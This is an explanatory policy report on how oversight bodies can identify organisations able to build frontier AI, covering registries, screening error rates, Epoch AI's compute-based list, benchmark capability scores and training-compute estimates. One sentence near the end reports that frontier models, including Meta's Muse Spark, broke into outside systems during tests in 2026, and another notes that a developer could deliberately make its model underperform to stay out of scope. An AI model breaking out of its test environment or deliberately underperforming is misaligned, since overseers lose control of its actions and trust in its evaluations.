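# Identifying Which Organisations Can Build Frontier AI

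## What oversight bodies need to find, and how their mistakes are counted

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. These models can write, program, analyse images and operate a computer about as well as any model can. Few organisations build them. Governments have started to put legal duties on those that do, so an oversight body's first job is to identify them. Some are well known, but others may have the chips, money and staff for a frontier model without having announced anything. The oversight body therefore needs to look for capable organisations, meaning those that have built a frontier model or could build one within about a year.

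The word "frontier" has no settled meaning. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists rival definitions based on relative capability, risk and the size of the training run, and notes that some people call the term hype. Much of the disagreement is between two meanings that Toner and Fist, two US policy researchers, distinguished in 2023 after a series of expert workshops. "Frontier" can mean the cutting edge, which moves as the field advances, or anything above a set level of risk, which in time includes models far behind the best. Toner and Fist thought the cutting-edge meaning more feasible for regulators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it to cover models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests, while *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power because the boundary keeps moving.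 A list of frontier developers therefore goes out of date even if it had no mistakes when it was drawn up.

Governments care about frontier AI mainly because models may have dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

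### What goes into a frontier model

The same survey lists the ingredients as data, specialised labour and computing power, and puts their cost for a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. The most expensive stage is pre-training, in which a model learns patterns from an enormous body of text and other material. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which a developer may own or rent. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to train it. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, a hundred million billion billion steps, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a digest of the survey. After pre-training, developers refine the model, which takes less computing power but a great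 deal of skilled work.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can bring an organisation close to the frontier with much less computing than usual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art systems. Distillation cannot push the frontier forward by itself, since it needs a stronger model to copy, but an organisation close behind the frontier still counts under a definition that reaches a year back.

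Anyone looking for capable organisations from outside has to rely on indicators, which are observable signs of capability, and four matter most here. Compute access, meaning the AI chips that an organisation owns, rents or can otherwise use, bears directly on whether it could carry out a large training run. Funding, revenue and spending suggest who could pay for one. The hiring and movement of researchers give some idea of where the know-how has gone. Publications and citations help identify groups that have done relevant science openly.

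All four are indirect measures. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes this point about inputs in general, and gives pre-training compute, which regulators favoured early on, as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. Testing the models would be more direct, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests sorting developers by test results where the aim is to prevent misuse of a particular capability. But testing requires a finished model and a developer willing to hand it over, so it cannot identify an organisation that is still nine months away from its first frontier model.

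### What a government does with the names

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued that a registry was needed because policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to tell them, and could not say who was training the most powerful models or who might get access to them. That gap has not closed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know least about systems that companies use internally and never release.

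Registration is common in other industries. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points out that a company that registers must name an agent who can accept legal papers, so that there is somebody to sue. US laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens register, and so do drug manufacturers. Under the EU's chemicals regulation, suppliers register any substance that they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. That threshold is easy to apply because chemicals can be weighed. Identifying organisations that can build frontier AI is harder because nobody has an equivalent measure of capability.

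Governments are considering three main instruments. A registry of models is a central database to which developers report each qualifying model, so that officials can follow what the technology can do. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers report before deployment. A registry of developers lists the companies, so that officials know who is responsible and whom to call. An export-control list is meant to deny certain goods, such as AI chips, to the parties it names, and sellers may not ship those goods to them without a licence.

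New York's RAISE Act will create a registry of large frontier developers when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large frontier developer, as the statute defines the term, must file a statement of its names, offices, principal owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. The state will publish a list of those that have filed.

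Both kinds of registry depend on developers coming forward. Hadfield and colleagues expected most compliance to come from people who mean no harm, and saw this as useful because developers who stay off the register may merit a closer look from law enforcement. But officials can only investigate unregistered developers if they have some other way of learning that they exist. Otherwise, the organisations missing from the register will mostly be the ones a government would most like to know about.

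### Counting the mistakes

A search can miss an organisation capable of building frontier AI or flag one that is not. The miss rate is the share of capable organisations that an indicator fails to flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-capable organisations that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged organisations that are capable. Lead time is how long before its first frontier model an organisation is flagged.

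A test can have a low false-alarm rate and still have low precision, though people often confuse the two measures. In an invented example, an agency screens 1,000 organisations, of which 20 are capable, using a test with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test flags 18 of the 20 capable organisations and 49 of the other 980, for a total of 67. Precision, the share of flagged organisations that are capable, is 18 divided by 67, or about 27%.

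In general, if *p* is the share of capable organisations in the pool, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}$$

and a few variations on the example show which terms do the work.

| Organisations screened | Capable | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Capable and flagged | Others flagged (expected) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
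| 1,000 | 20 | 10% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 10% | 5% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 10% | 5% | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0% | 5% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10% | 1% | 18 | 9.8 | 65% |

The same test's precision ranges from 3.5% to 82%, depending on how rare capable organisations are. Reducing false alarms raises precision much more than eliminating every miss, which barely changes it. But to reach 90% precision in the original pool, the agency could have no more than 2 false alarms among 980 organisations.

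The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found that rarity had the same effect when lie detectors were used to screen US security staff for spies. It compared the effects of the test's accuracy, the threshold for a positive result and the base rate, meaning how common deception is among the people tested. The base rate mattered by far the most. A criminal suspect who had a 50% chance of being guilty before the test and then failed it would have an 81% chance of being deceptive, while an employee who failed the same test in a workforce with one spy per thousand would have a 0.4% chance.

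Designers of tests seldom advertise precision, the share of a test's alarms that are real. Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, written for managers of US military and homeland-security programmes, observes that developers judge a detector by how many threats it catches and how much harmless clutter sets it off, while operators care about precision. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) similarly complains that the major validation studies of tools courts use to predict violence typically report a general accuracy score and rarely the precision at the cut-off in use.

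Another weakness of the false-alarm rate is that it depends on which organisations are in the pool. If 9,000 bakeries were added to the 1,000 organisations in the example and the test flagged none of them, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to about 0.5%, and the indicator would look ten times better. The agency would still have the same 67 names, 49 of them wrong. A false-alarm rate is therefore of little use without a description of the pool.

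The true base rate is also unknown. The National Research Council thought this was true of every screening problem, though rough bounds are possible. For frontier AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Publishing a framework does not make a company capable, and a secretive developer would not publish one, but the figure makes 20 capable organisations a more sensible guess than 2,000.

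The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a measure similar to lead time in nuclear inspection. Its "detection time" is the time available to notice a step on the path to a weapon, and the agency plans the frequency of its checks around it. The agency estimates that turning highly enriched uranium metal into finished weapon components takes 7 to 10 days, and that starting from low-enriched uranium takes 3 to 12 months. For AI, an indicator that reacts when pre-training begins gives officials weeks or months of lead time, but one that reacts to a product launch gives them none, however low its miss rate.

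### Which mistakes an oversight body can afford

How bad is a list that is 27% right? That depends on what happens to the 49 organisations that should not be on it.

A public register can tolerate many mistaken inclusions because each does little harm. An organisation that receives a letter by mistake can explain that it builds no frontier models. If it files anyway, under rules like New York's, it discloses its owners and pays a share of the office's running costs, and the listing may embarrass it. Missing a developer is a worse error, since a register is meant to be complete. The office also cannot rely on the fine to make missing developers file. New York's penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, on top of unpaid assessments and any other liability. That is $365,000 a year, a small sum compared with the cost of a leading system.

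An inspection programme has to investigate every false alarm it raises. The National Research Council's *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage* notes that airport staff must open every wrongly flagged bag by hand. The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability in its nuclear accounting tests at around 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies it must investigate. It tolerates more misses, and some of its sampling plans aim for only a 20% chance of detection. An AI inspectorate that could make 20 visits a year would need more than three years to get through the 67 names, and by then an organisation one year from the frontier would have reached it. False alarms also lead people to ignore warnings. Cazares recalls that someone on a US warship off Bahrain in 1987 had switched off the audible radar alarm because the beeping bothered him. The operator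 was looking away when the silent warning flashed, and the Iraqi attack killed 37 sailors.

One remedy is to use a cheap test to decide who gets an expensive one. In a worked example from Cazares, a cargo scanner checks 10,100 items, 100 of them dangerous, and raises 590 alarms, of which 15% are real. A slower scanner then re-examines those 590 items and raises 108 alarms, of which 81% are real. Together the two scans miss 12 threats, compared with 10 for the first scan alone. If a second test of the 67 organisations had the slower scanner's error rates, it would leave about 18 capable ones and 2 others. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests rest on the same guess about who owns a data centre, the second will mostly repeat the first's errors.

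A chip ban is the hardest case. At 27% precision, it would cut off nearly three harmless organisations for every capable one, and they would lose equipment that their business may depend on. Missing a capable organisation is also serious, because it can go on buying chips and will keep them after the error is discovered. Moving the threshold does not solve this because, as the National Research Council explains for the polygraph, it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a more accurate test. A government that wants to ban sales to named organisations therefore needs evidence about each one, and can use a screening indicator only to decide which to investigate.

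## Deciding who counts as capable and making a list to test against

Measuring how many capable organisations an indicator misses requires a list of organisations known to be capable. Which organisations are on that list depends heavily on how its compilers define "capable". Two defensible lists for 2025, one based on the size of training runs and the other on test results, name 15 organisations between them but share only 4.

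### Has built, or could build

Checking whether an organisation has built a frontier model is much easier than checking whether it could build one within a year. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, named Microsoft as one of seven companies with enough AI hardware for large-scale training. It then listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and none of them was Microsoft's. A list of organisations that have built such models would therefore leave out Microsoft, although few people would doubt that it could train one within a year. Oracle is harder to classify. Epoch AI counts it among five companies that together held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but a company can own chips without employing people who can design a frontier model.

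To decide whether Oracle counts as capable, an assessor would have to look at its chips, money and staff, which are the indicators the list is meant to test. Chips would then look like an excellent indicator simply because the assessor had used them to choose the names. Listing organisations that have built a frontier model avoids most of this problem, and in hindsight assessors can also count those that were about to build one. For example, a developer that released its first frontier model in November 2025 was within a year of having one from November 2024 onwards, so an indicator that flagged it in December 2024 was right eleven months ahead. However, this method misses organisations that could have built a model but chose not to. Flagging them will look like a false alarm, so measured false-alarm rates will be somewhat too high.

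Organisations can also fall behind, so a reference list needs a date. Inflection AI built two of the 33 models on Epoch's list, each trained with about 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knows of, used about 50 times as much compute. Inflection will lose its place on the reference list unless it builds something better.

### Model, laboratory, company or state

Counting by model gives the most weight to the developers that release most often. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of Epoch's 33 models. An indicator that flagged only those three companies would miss 42% of the models but 75% of the 12 developers. The second figure is the relevant one for a government that wants to know which developers to contact.

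What counts as one model is also not always clear. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Irish research group AIAL, reviews the training-data summaries that EU law requires. The reviewers found a summary for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol, and could not tell whether Sol was legally a separate model. Google had covered a family of models in one document, while Anthropic had written separate documents.

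Laboratories are easier to count, but they merge and change their names. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) ranked DeepMind and Google as separate developers because DeepMind had built several large models before it merged with Google's AI team in 2023. Epoch lists them as one developer in its 10^25 list. xAI, which makes Grok, appears in Epoch's newer data as SpaceXAI. Someone searching by laboratory name could easily count one organisation twice or miss it.

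At the other extreme, the unit could be a state. One of the 33 models is Metabrain, from Saudi Arabia's state-controlled oil company, Aramco, and Rahman and colleagues attributed 2 of the 81 large models they found in 2024 to government institutions. Using the state as the unit makes sense for a ministry with its own secret laboratory, but less sense for Aramco, which a regulator can write to and inspect like any other company.

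The corporate group is the most practical unit for a reference list. It usually controls the chips and the budget even when a subsidiary does the research, and it stays the same when a laboratory is renamed. Under this rule, DeepMind counts as Google and the Qwen team as Alibaba, while Aramco counts as its own company.

### How Epoch AI compiled its list

Epoch chose 10^25 FLOP because the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models above that threshold. It started with the companies it already knew to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. It reviewed these seven companies' recent model releases exhaustively. It looked more briefly at other developers in its database and at the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

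Epoch used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and public leaderboards to find lesser-known developers. It took three models that it knew or believed to be above the threshold (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra) and looked for any other model that scored at least as well as the weakest of them. To find Chinese developers, it searched two leaderboards that focus on China and examined every model ranked above models known to fall just short of 10^25 FLOP.

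Epoch then estimated each candidate's training compute. Where a developer had published the model's size and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and how long they ran, Epoch calculated compute from those figures. Otherwise it estimated compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve to models whose compute was known and read off the compute matching the candidate's score, then took the median across benchmarks. To check this method, Epoch left out each model with known compute in turn and estimated its compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have put it on the list by mistake.

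The resulting list had 33 models from 12 developers, with the newest model dating from mid-2025. Epoch thought another 22 models were below the threshold but could not rule them out. Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and NVIDIA qualify only narrowly and would drop out if the threshold were 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Only xAI and Anthropic have models with numerical estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic's estimate is speculative.

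The number of models has grown since. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. GovAI's forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, puts the total at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, so a 10^26 threshold would by then catch about as many models as the 10^25 threshold did in mid-2025. This may not mean many more developers, because the same companies keep releasing models.

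### Why this list makes compute look good

Epoch searched hardest where it already knew there was hardware. That was a sensible way to find large training runs, but using the resulting list to test hardware as an indicator can make hardware look like a better indicator than it is. Suppose there are 20 capable developers, 10 with well-known chip holdings and 10 without. A thorough search finds all of the first 10, but it finds the others only if they publish benchmark results, which 5 of them do. An indicator based on known chip holdings flags 10 of the 15 developers on the list, so its miss rate appears to be 33%. Its true miss rate is 50%, because it also misses the 5 developers that the search didn't find.

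In Epoch's case the damage is probably moderate. Six of the 12 developers were among the seven companies it reviewed exhaustively, but the other six (Anthropic, Mistral, Zhipu, Huawei, Inflection and Aramco) made the list without such a review. Epoch also considered hardware at a later stage, including eight models partly because their developers had the computing resources for a run of that size. All eight belong to OpenAI or Google, which have other models on the list, so removing them would cut the number of models to 25 and leave the developers unchanged. Nobody can tell from the list how many developers had enough chips but kept quiet about them and published no scores.

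Epoch inferred some of its compute figures from test results, which creates a second circularity. Any study that used those figures to show that training compute correlates with high scores would partly be comparing the scores with themselves.

### A list based on capability

The alternative is to judge a model by how well it performs, regardless of how it was made. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out how a regulator could measure them.

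Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and their method relies on this. They collected the results of 33 models (coincidentally the same number as on Epoch's list) on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has academic multiple-choice questions with ten options each, GPQA-Diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes, MATH level 5 has the hardest problems from a mathematics set, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. They rescaled each benchmark so that none would dominate because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination, called the first component, accounted for 69% of the variation, and they interpreted it as general capability.

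The weights turned out nearly equal. With each benchmark score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is

$$\text{capability} = 2.60\,\text{MMLU-Pro} + 3.27\,\text{GPQA} + 2.30\,\text{MATH} + 1.98\,\text{HumanEval} - 5.25$$

A regulator then picks a reference model, whose score becomes the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an illustration. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.763, 0.551, 0.662 and 0.884 on the four benchmarks. Its combined score is about 1.8, which is above the cut-off.

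To save money, they suggest testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. Only models that also did well enough on GPQA-Diamond and MATH would go on to the expensive tests, which involve carrying out programming projects.

Some models change places when capability replaces training compute:

| Model | Developer | Epoch's estimate of training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Passes the GPT-4o cut-off? |
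|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | not among the 33 above 10^25 | 1.83 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.11 | yes |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.99 | reference |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 | no |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 1.6 × 10^25 | 0.49 | no |

Nine of the 33 models reach the cut-off, and they come from five developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Epoch's list omits DeepSeek and Alibaba but includes Meta and Mistral, none of whose tested models reached the cut-off.

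The list of capable developers depends heavily on the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice than GPT-4o. Their table includes an early version of o1, which scored 2.79. With that score as the cut-off, only two models pass, both from OpenAI, and the list shrinks from five developers to one. Even with GPT-4o as the reference, Mistral only narrowly misses the list. Its best model scored 0.94, which is 0.05 below the cut-off, and would have passed with an extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond. Hobbhahn and colleagues showed that the overall ranking changes little when they drop a benchmark or add some noise, but even a small change could affect whether Mistral makes the list.

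Testing errors can also misclassify a developer. DeepSeek-R1 came third from bottom because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before giving an answer. If the testers had tried only R1, DeepSeek would not have made the list. A developer could also deliberately make its model underperform to stay out of scope. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect commercial reputation to discourage this, since customers see the same scores. That seems right for companies that sell access to their models, but much less so for others.

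Benchmarks also become outdated as models improve. HumanEval was probably too easy to separate the best models by May 2025, and the proposal calls for new benchmarks and thresholds every six months. A narrow set of tests can mislead as well. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. That result alone doesn't show that OLMo's developer is capable, because the two models may differ on other tasks.

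None of these benchmarks tests directly for dangerous capabilities. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the risks the AI Act addresses, and point out that the benchmarks were designed for other purposes. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes more expensive tests for any model that passes a general capability threshold or is meant for a high-risk field. These tests would cover cyber offence, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

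Such tests are useful for deciding what duties a developer should have, but they are a poor basis for a reference list because they are still immature and a list made from published results would favour developers that test openly. The list would also have to cover specialised systems, such as an advanced successor to the protein-folding model AlphaFold, which Toner and Fist thought could pose serious risks despite being very different from a general-purpose model.

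### What neither kind of list contains

Both methods start from a public announcement or a model that outsiders can use, so they miss models that a developer keeps to itself. The AI Act has a similar gap, according to Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), because its definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, the European Commission requires developers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it may learn of some before the public does.

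An unreleased model affects a list of capable organisations only if its developer is not already on it. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic was already known to be capable. But the list could miss an organisation that has never released a model. Rahman and colleagues searched leaderboards, model repositories and news in 15 languages besides English, and still did not know how many large models developers had kept secret. They thought it would be useful to work out which organisations could build such models, but left this outside the scope of their project. They also found products whose underlying model was unknown. Salesforce's EinsteinGPT, for instance, might have run on Salesforce's own model or on one of OpenAI's.

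Secrecy about training is a milder problem. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing details such as model size and training time for several of their largest systems. This makes compute estimates less certain, and Epoch AI's *AI Models* gives the estimates it labels speculative a margin of error of up to a factor of 30 in either direction. These three companies stay on any list regardless. A less famous developer that published equally little could drop off a compute list, though a capability list would still include it if outsiders could test its model.

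Official records might eventually fill some of the gaps. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrecy. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that more than 30 providers received one, but the Commission has not published all the names. Developers file very unevenly when filing is voluntary or they are under little pressure. AIAL found 39 of the required training summaries and thought about 20 were missing. Among Chinese developers, only MiniMax had published one, so a list made from these documents would have left out DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

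### Two reference lists

Each method has its own bias, so an indicator should be tested against both lists. If it does well against one and badly against the other, the difference may come from how the lists were made.

The training-compute list dates from mid-2025 and consists of the 12 developers behind Epoch's 33 models. The capability list, which nobody publishes in this form, dates from November 2025 and has seven members. Five passed the GPT-4o cut-off, and the other two, Moonshot and xAI, are included on other evidence. Moonshot qualifies through Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the data accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released less than five months earlier, scores 146.2, with overlapping margins of error. The evidence for xAI is weaker.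 Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessors did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which implies that it was roughly level with them.

| Organisation | Training-compute list, mid-2025 (largest estimated run, FLOP) | Capability list, November 2025 (qualifying model) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
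| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 | o3-mini |
| xAI | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | Grok 4 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2 × 10^25 (still in training) | – |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4-Plus, 3.6 × 10^25 | – |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10^25 | – |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 | – (narrowly missed) |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10^25 | – |
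| Huawei | Pangu Ultra, 1.1 × 10^25 | – |
| Saudi Aramco | Metabrain, 1.1 × 10^25 | – |
| Inflection AI | Inflection-2, 1.0 × 10^25 | – |
| Alibaba | – | Qwen2.5-72B |
| DeepSeek | – | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Moonshot AI | – | Kimi K2 Thinking |

A dash in the last column may mean only that a developer's models were not tested. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested models from only eight developers, which did not include ByteDance, Zhipu, NVIDIA, Huawei, Aramco or Inflection.

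By December 2026 both lists are more than a year old, which makes them useful for testing whether earlier evidence would have picked out the right organisations, but not for judging who is capable now. Meta would probably join an updated capability list, because Huxiu counts Meta's Muse Spark among the frontier models that broke into outside systems during tests in summer 2026. An updated list would also need to check Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei, which AIAL names among the Chinese companies with recent models.

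## Training compute as an indicator

The main strength of training compute as an indicator is that a larger run reliably produces a better model, as long as developers train their models in much the same way. Its main weakness is that it can miss capable developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are all on the capability list from November 2025, but none of them is on the training-compute list from a few months earlier.

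### Why larger runs produce better models

In pre-training, a model predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, over and over, and adjusts its parameters to reduce its error. The average error, known as the loss, falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law, and it has roughly the form

$$L(C) = L_{\min} + aC^{-b}$$

where *C* is training compute, *L*<sub>min</sub> is the error that no amount of computing removes, and *a* and *b* are positive constants fitted to past runs. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the removable part of the error by the same proportion. More parameters let a model store more patterns and more text gives it more patterns to learn, and training compute reflects both. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that developers get the most from a run by keeping the two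 in certain proportions, so a badly balanced run wastes some of its compute.

A low loss matters only if it makes the model more useful. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. These correlations are imperfect. On some tests, larger models did worse than smaller ones, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. It should be somewhat better for identifying capable organisations, because that doesn't depend on the link between capabilities and risk.

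### Estimating the size of a run

An outsider who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate its training compute with a simple formula. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction:

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these the formula takes the active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for its larger model, V4-Pro. The estimate is

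$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) = 9.7 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is 3% below the EU's line of 10^25. Slightly more than a trillion extra tokens would have taken V4-Pro over it. The formula also leaves out some operations, such as those that compare tokens with one another, so it can't settle which side of the line the model is on. Someone with only the official model card that DeepSeek (2026) published could not have done the sum at all, because the card omits the number of tokens.

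The other method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by how long they ran. Heim and Koessler calculate that one NVIDIA A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data, so the estimate also needs a utilisation rate, the share of full speed they reach.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. Assuming 35% utilisation, the run used between 1.1 × 10^26 and 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently worked out from benchmark scores. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of 10^26 FLOP. The higher range is probably the better estimate, since Epoch considers its evidence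 about the cluster stronger than its evidence about the FLOP.

Heim and Koessler argue that such details are not critical while the largest training runs grow fourfold every year. That is a fair point about the trend, but it doesn't help a regulator decide about a developer that is 3% from the compute threshold.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose using training compute as a first filter to identify models that warrant notification and some testing. The test results, rather than compute, would then determine which safety measures a developer must take. The EU already takes this approach with online platforms, where those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their risks.

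Training compute has practical advantages over other indicators. Developers can calculate it easily and estimate it before training starts, whereas regulators can test a model only once it is finished and count its users only after launch. Cloud companies can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing its data or code. Training cost also rises with compute, so a compute threshold keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, assuming an optimistic price for renting chips. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) adds that without a threshold, somebody would have to run thousands of evaluations on models that obviously pose no serious risk.

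The computer scientist Sara Hooker, the best-known critic, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, which makes fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler reply that an initial filter can be crude because better tests follow it, and that regulators can update the threshold. The later tests remove false alarms, but they do not catch risky models below the threshold, because those models never reach them.

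Other critics worry that developers will hide their training, for example by spreading it over many sites. Transformer replied that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie brazenly to a government about it. Heim and Koessler add that a developer who deliberately uses less compute gets a worse model. Both replies are convincing for the largest runs but weaker near the EU's threshold, where the computing costs a few million dollars and many more organisations could pay for it.

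Caputo argues that nearly every frontier AI law, in force or in draft, assumes that developers make progress mainly by scaling up pre-training. If they find other ways, more companies will reach the frontier by more routes, and regulators will no longer be able to watch only a short list of large firms. Heim and Koessler expected any such change to be gradual, which would leave time to adapt. Transformer suggested counting other kinds of compute as well, or covering any model that matches the capabilities of those above the compute threshold. The second suggestion would cover models that reach the frontier by other routes, but it would require the capability tests that the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

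### Capable models below the line

DeepSeek's R1 already showed the problem in January 2025. Epoch AI reports that R1 matched the performance of OpenAI's o1, and that V3, the model R1 was built from, used about a tenth of the training compute of Meta's Llama 3. Since the largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, V3 used about 4 × 10^24, less than half the EU's threshold.

Several newer models are also below 10^25. The table applies the same formula to the figures in *DeepSeek-V4*, in Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), and in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

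| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |

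DeepSeek judged V4-Pro's reasoning to be 3 to 6 months behind the frontier, which makes DeepSeek a capable organisation under a definition that includes developers up to a year behind. Before post-training, V4.1-Flash was about as good as V4-Pro at reasoning and coding, with less than half the compute. The finished model matches leading closed models on several tests of computer work, but trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

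Moonshot AI has probably crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold since then. *Kimi K3*, its documentation for a July 2026 model, lists 104 billion active parameters, so K3 exceeds the threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained K2 on almost that many, and DeepSeek now uses two or three times as many.

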